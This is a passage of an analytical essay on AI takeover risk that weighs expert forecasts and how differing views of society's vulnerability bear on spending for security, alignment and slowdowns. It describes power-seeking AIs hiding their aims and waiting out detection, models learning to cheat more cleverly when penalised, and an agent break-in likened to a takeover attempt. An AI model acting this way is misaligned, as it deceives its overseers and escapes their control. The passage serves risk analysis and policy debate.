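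He also gives reasons why this might not work. AI could improve too fast for people to respond between failures. If safe methods cost more or produce weaker AI, cautious companies will fall behind careless ones. AIs that have done nothing wrong so far may just be waiting for a better opportunity.

That last problem can make people too confident. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 AI systems running large companies secretly want power. Over a year, 90 of them make clumsy attempts to take it, and their owners catch and remove them. The next year passes without an incident. People might conclude that they had solved the problem, but the ten power-seeking systems left are the most patient or the best at hiding. They may also have read about the 90 that failed.

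A poor repair can do something similar to a single AI. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) notes that penalising AI models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In the three lectures it introduces, given in Toronto in November, Christiano argues that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Those are large exceptions, and with them the comparison would also fit many burglaries and coups. But if he is right, people have already had a useful warning, before an AI with larger ambitions tried the same thing.

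### Recent forecasts

Few recent forecasts separate the chance that AI will attempt a takeover from the chance that it will succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats an AI's abilities and its tendency to use them harmfully as separate conditions for loss of control, but says only that experts disagree greatly about how likely loss of control is.

Most surveys ask for a single probability. AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but it collected the answers in December 2024, and only about a tenth of the researchers it contacted replied. One researcher who answered 10% might think that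 AIs are unlikely to attempt a takeover but would be hard to stop, while another might think that they will probably try and nearly always fail. These two researchers would want very different policies. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more, and their reasons could differ in the same way.

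Other studies measure harm from any cause. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far short of takeover. One of the 24 risks was AI pursuing its own goals. In comments summarised in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some experts thought this could be "rapidly catastrophic", while others denied that AI has goals of its own. This disagreement is about whether AI would attempt a takeover, so it doesn't show how well our defences would cope with an attempt.

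The most useful of these studies, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), compares smaller disasters with larger ones. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. The median chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. So these experts expect most AI disasters to stay limited, and some said early disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one. But most of the smaller disasters they had in mind were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, few of which would be attempts to take power. An AI could also take over without killing a tenth of humanity.

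Christiano comes closest to giving separate estimates. He devoted one lecture to why AI might try to take over and another to why it might succeed. He told reporters in October that there is a "real chance" that within 6 to 18 months people will face AIs that would be very hard to beat if they chose to fight, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. That is a claim about success alone. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the podcast's host, who gives Christiano's estimate as a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. On the same podcast, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), he gave a 10% chance of an AI takeover within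 a year. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.3

This suggests he sees roughly a 30% chance that an AI powerful enough to take over would do so within the year. But the two figures may rest on different assumptions about how people respond, and overthrowing one government is different from taking over the world.

His estimates have also changed quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Over about the same period, his estimate of the chance that AI research would keep accelerating rose from one half to about two thirds. So he seems to have become more worried mainly because he expects powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to improve our defences. He says these numbers are his personal opinion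 and have no mathematical model behind them. He thinks the chance of takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He expects them to be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high.

### What each view implies for spending

In Carlsmith's calculation, halving the probability of any one of the six steps halves the overall probability. The best use of money therefore depends on which step is cheapest to make less likely, and people with different views about the world's vulnerability disagree about which step that is.

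| View | Security and other defences | Alignment | Slowing development |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable AI could defeat humanity | Might hold back weaker AIs and gain some time | Essential, because in the end only the AI's goals would protect people | Essential until alignment works |
| Existing defences make takeover very hard | The main task, along with limiting what AIs can access | Worth doing, but people could survive a failure | Hard to justify, because it delays the benefits |
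| Defences can improve as fast as AI | The main task, and urgent | Needed for at least one of the leading AIs | Useful if defenders use the extra time |
| People will hand over power without a break-in | Little help against an AI with a valid account | Helps if AIs have hidden goals, but not enough by itself | Slower adoption matters more than slower research |

The first view gives the strongest case for slowing down. If nothing outside the AI can stop it, the only ways to reduce the risk are to give it the right goals or not to build it yet. Security would still be worth some money, particularly against AIs of roughly human ability, like those Karnofsky describes.

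People who trust existing defences should still want to fund their upkeep. That trust depends on AIs having limited access, people noticing failures, and human workers remaining necessary, but all of these could change as AI companies and armies automate their work. For them, the most valuable spending might be on keeping people able to run power stations and hospitals without AI.

If Buterin is right, timing matters more. Delaying AI development by a year could help a lot, but only if someone spends that year building defences. A slowdown that stopped everyone except the leader could be worse than no slowdown, because his defences depend on several developers staying close in capability.

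If people give power away to AIs, money would be best spent on checking what AIs do with their access and keeping them out of roles where nobody could replace them. Preventing gradual disempowerment would also take laws and institutions that keep governments and companies dependent on people.

These kinds of spending also affect one another. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's proposal to pause improvements in the methods behind the most advanced AI until security and alignment are ready. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful AI and then delayed using it for safety reasons, somebody might steal the AI or the techniques behind it. A slowdown would then let the thief take the lead. So even someone who doubts that security could contain a superintelligence has a reason to fund it, because a pause might not last without it. A slowdown could also strengthen deterrence, because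 the balance of power would shift more slowly and each model would stay in use longer, giving it more to lose by rebelling.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers supported slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. We can't tell from this which view of vulnerability they hold, because people with at least three of the four views could support some kind of slowdown.

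Someone who can't decide between the views could average them, but the average doesn't show which case most of the risk comes from. If the probability of the fifth step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the overall risk is about 6.4%, and nine tenths of it comes from the case where our defences are weak. That is a reason to spend most of the money on things that would still help in that case, such as alignment and the ability to slow down. Spending all of it on them would be a mistake, because defences might be much cheaper to improve, and better defences would also discourage some AIs from trying to take over.

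More evidence may not bring the two sides together quickly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how people worried about AI and sceptics looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's most important questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics cared more about whether lethal new technologies would appear and whether AIs would demonstrate harmful power-seeking. In many cases, answering one group's questions would not have persuaded the other. A convincing advance in alignment might therefore reassure the worried group but make little difference to the sceptics, who would be more likely to change their minds if an AI tried to seize power and did serious harm.
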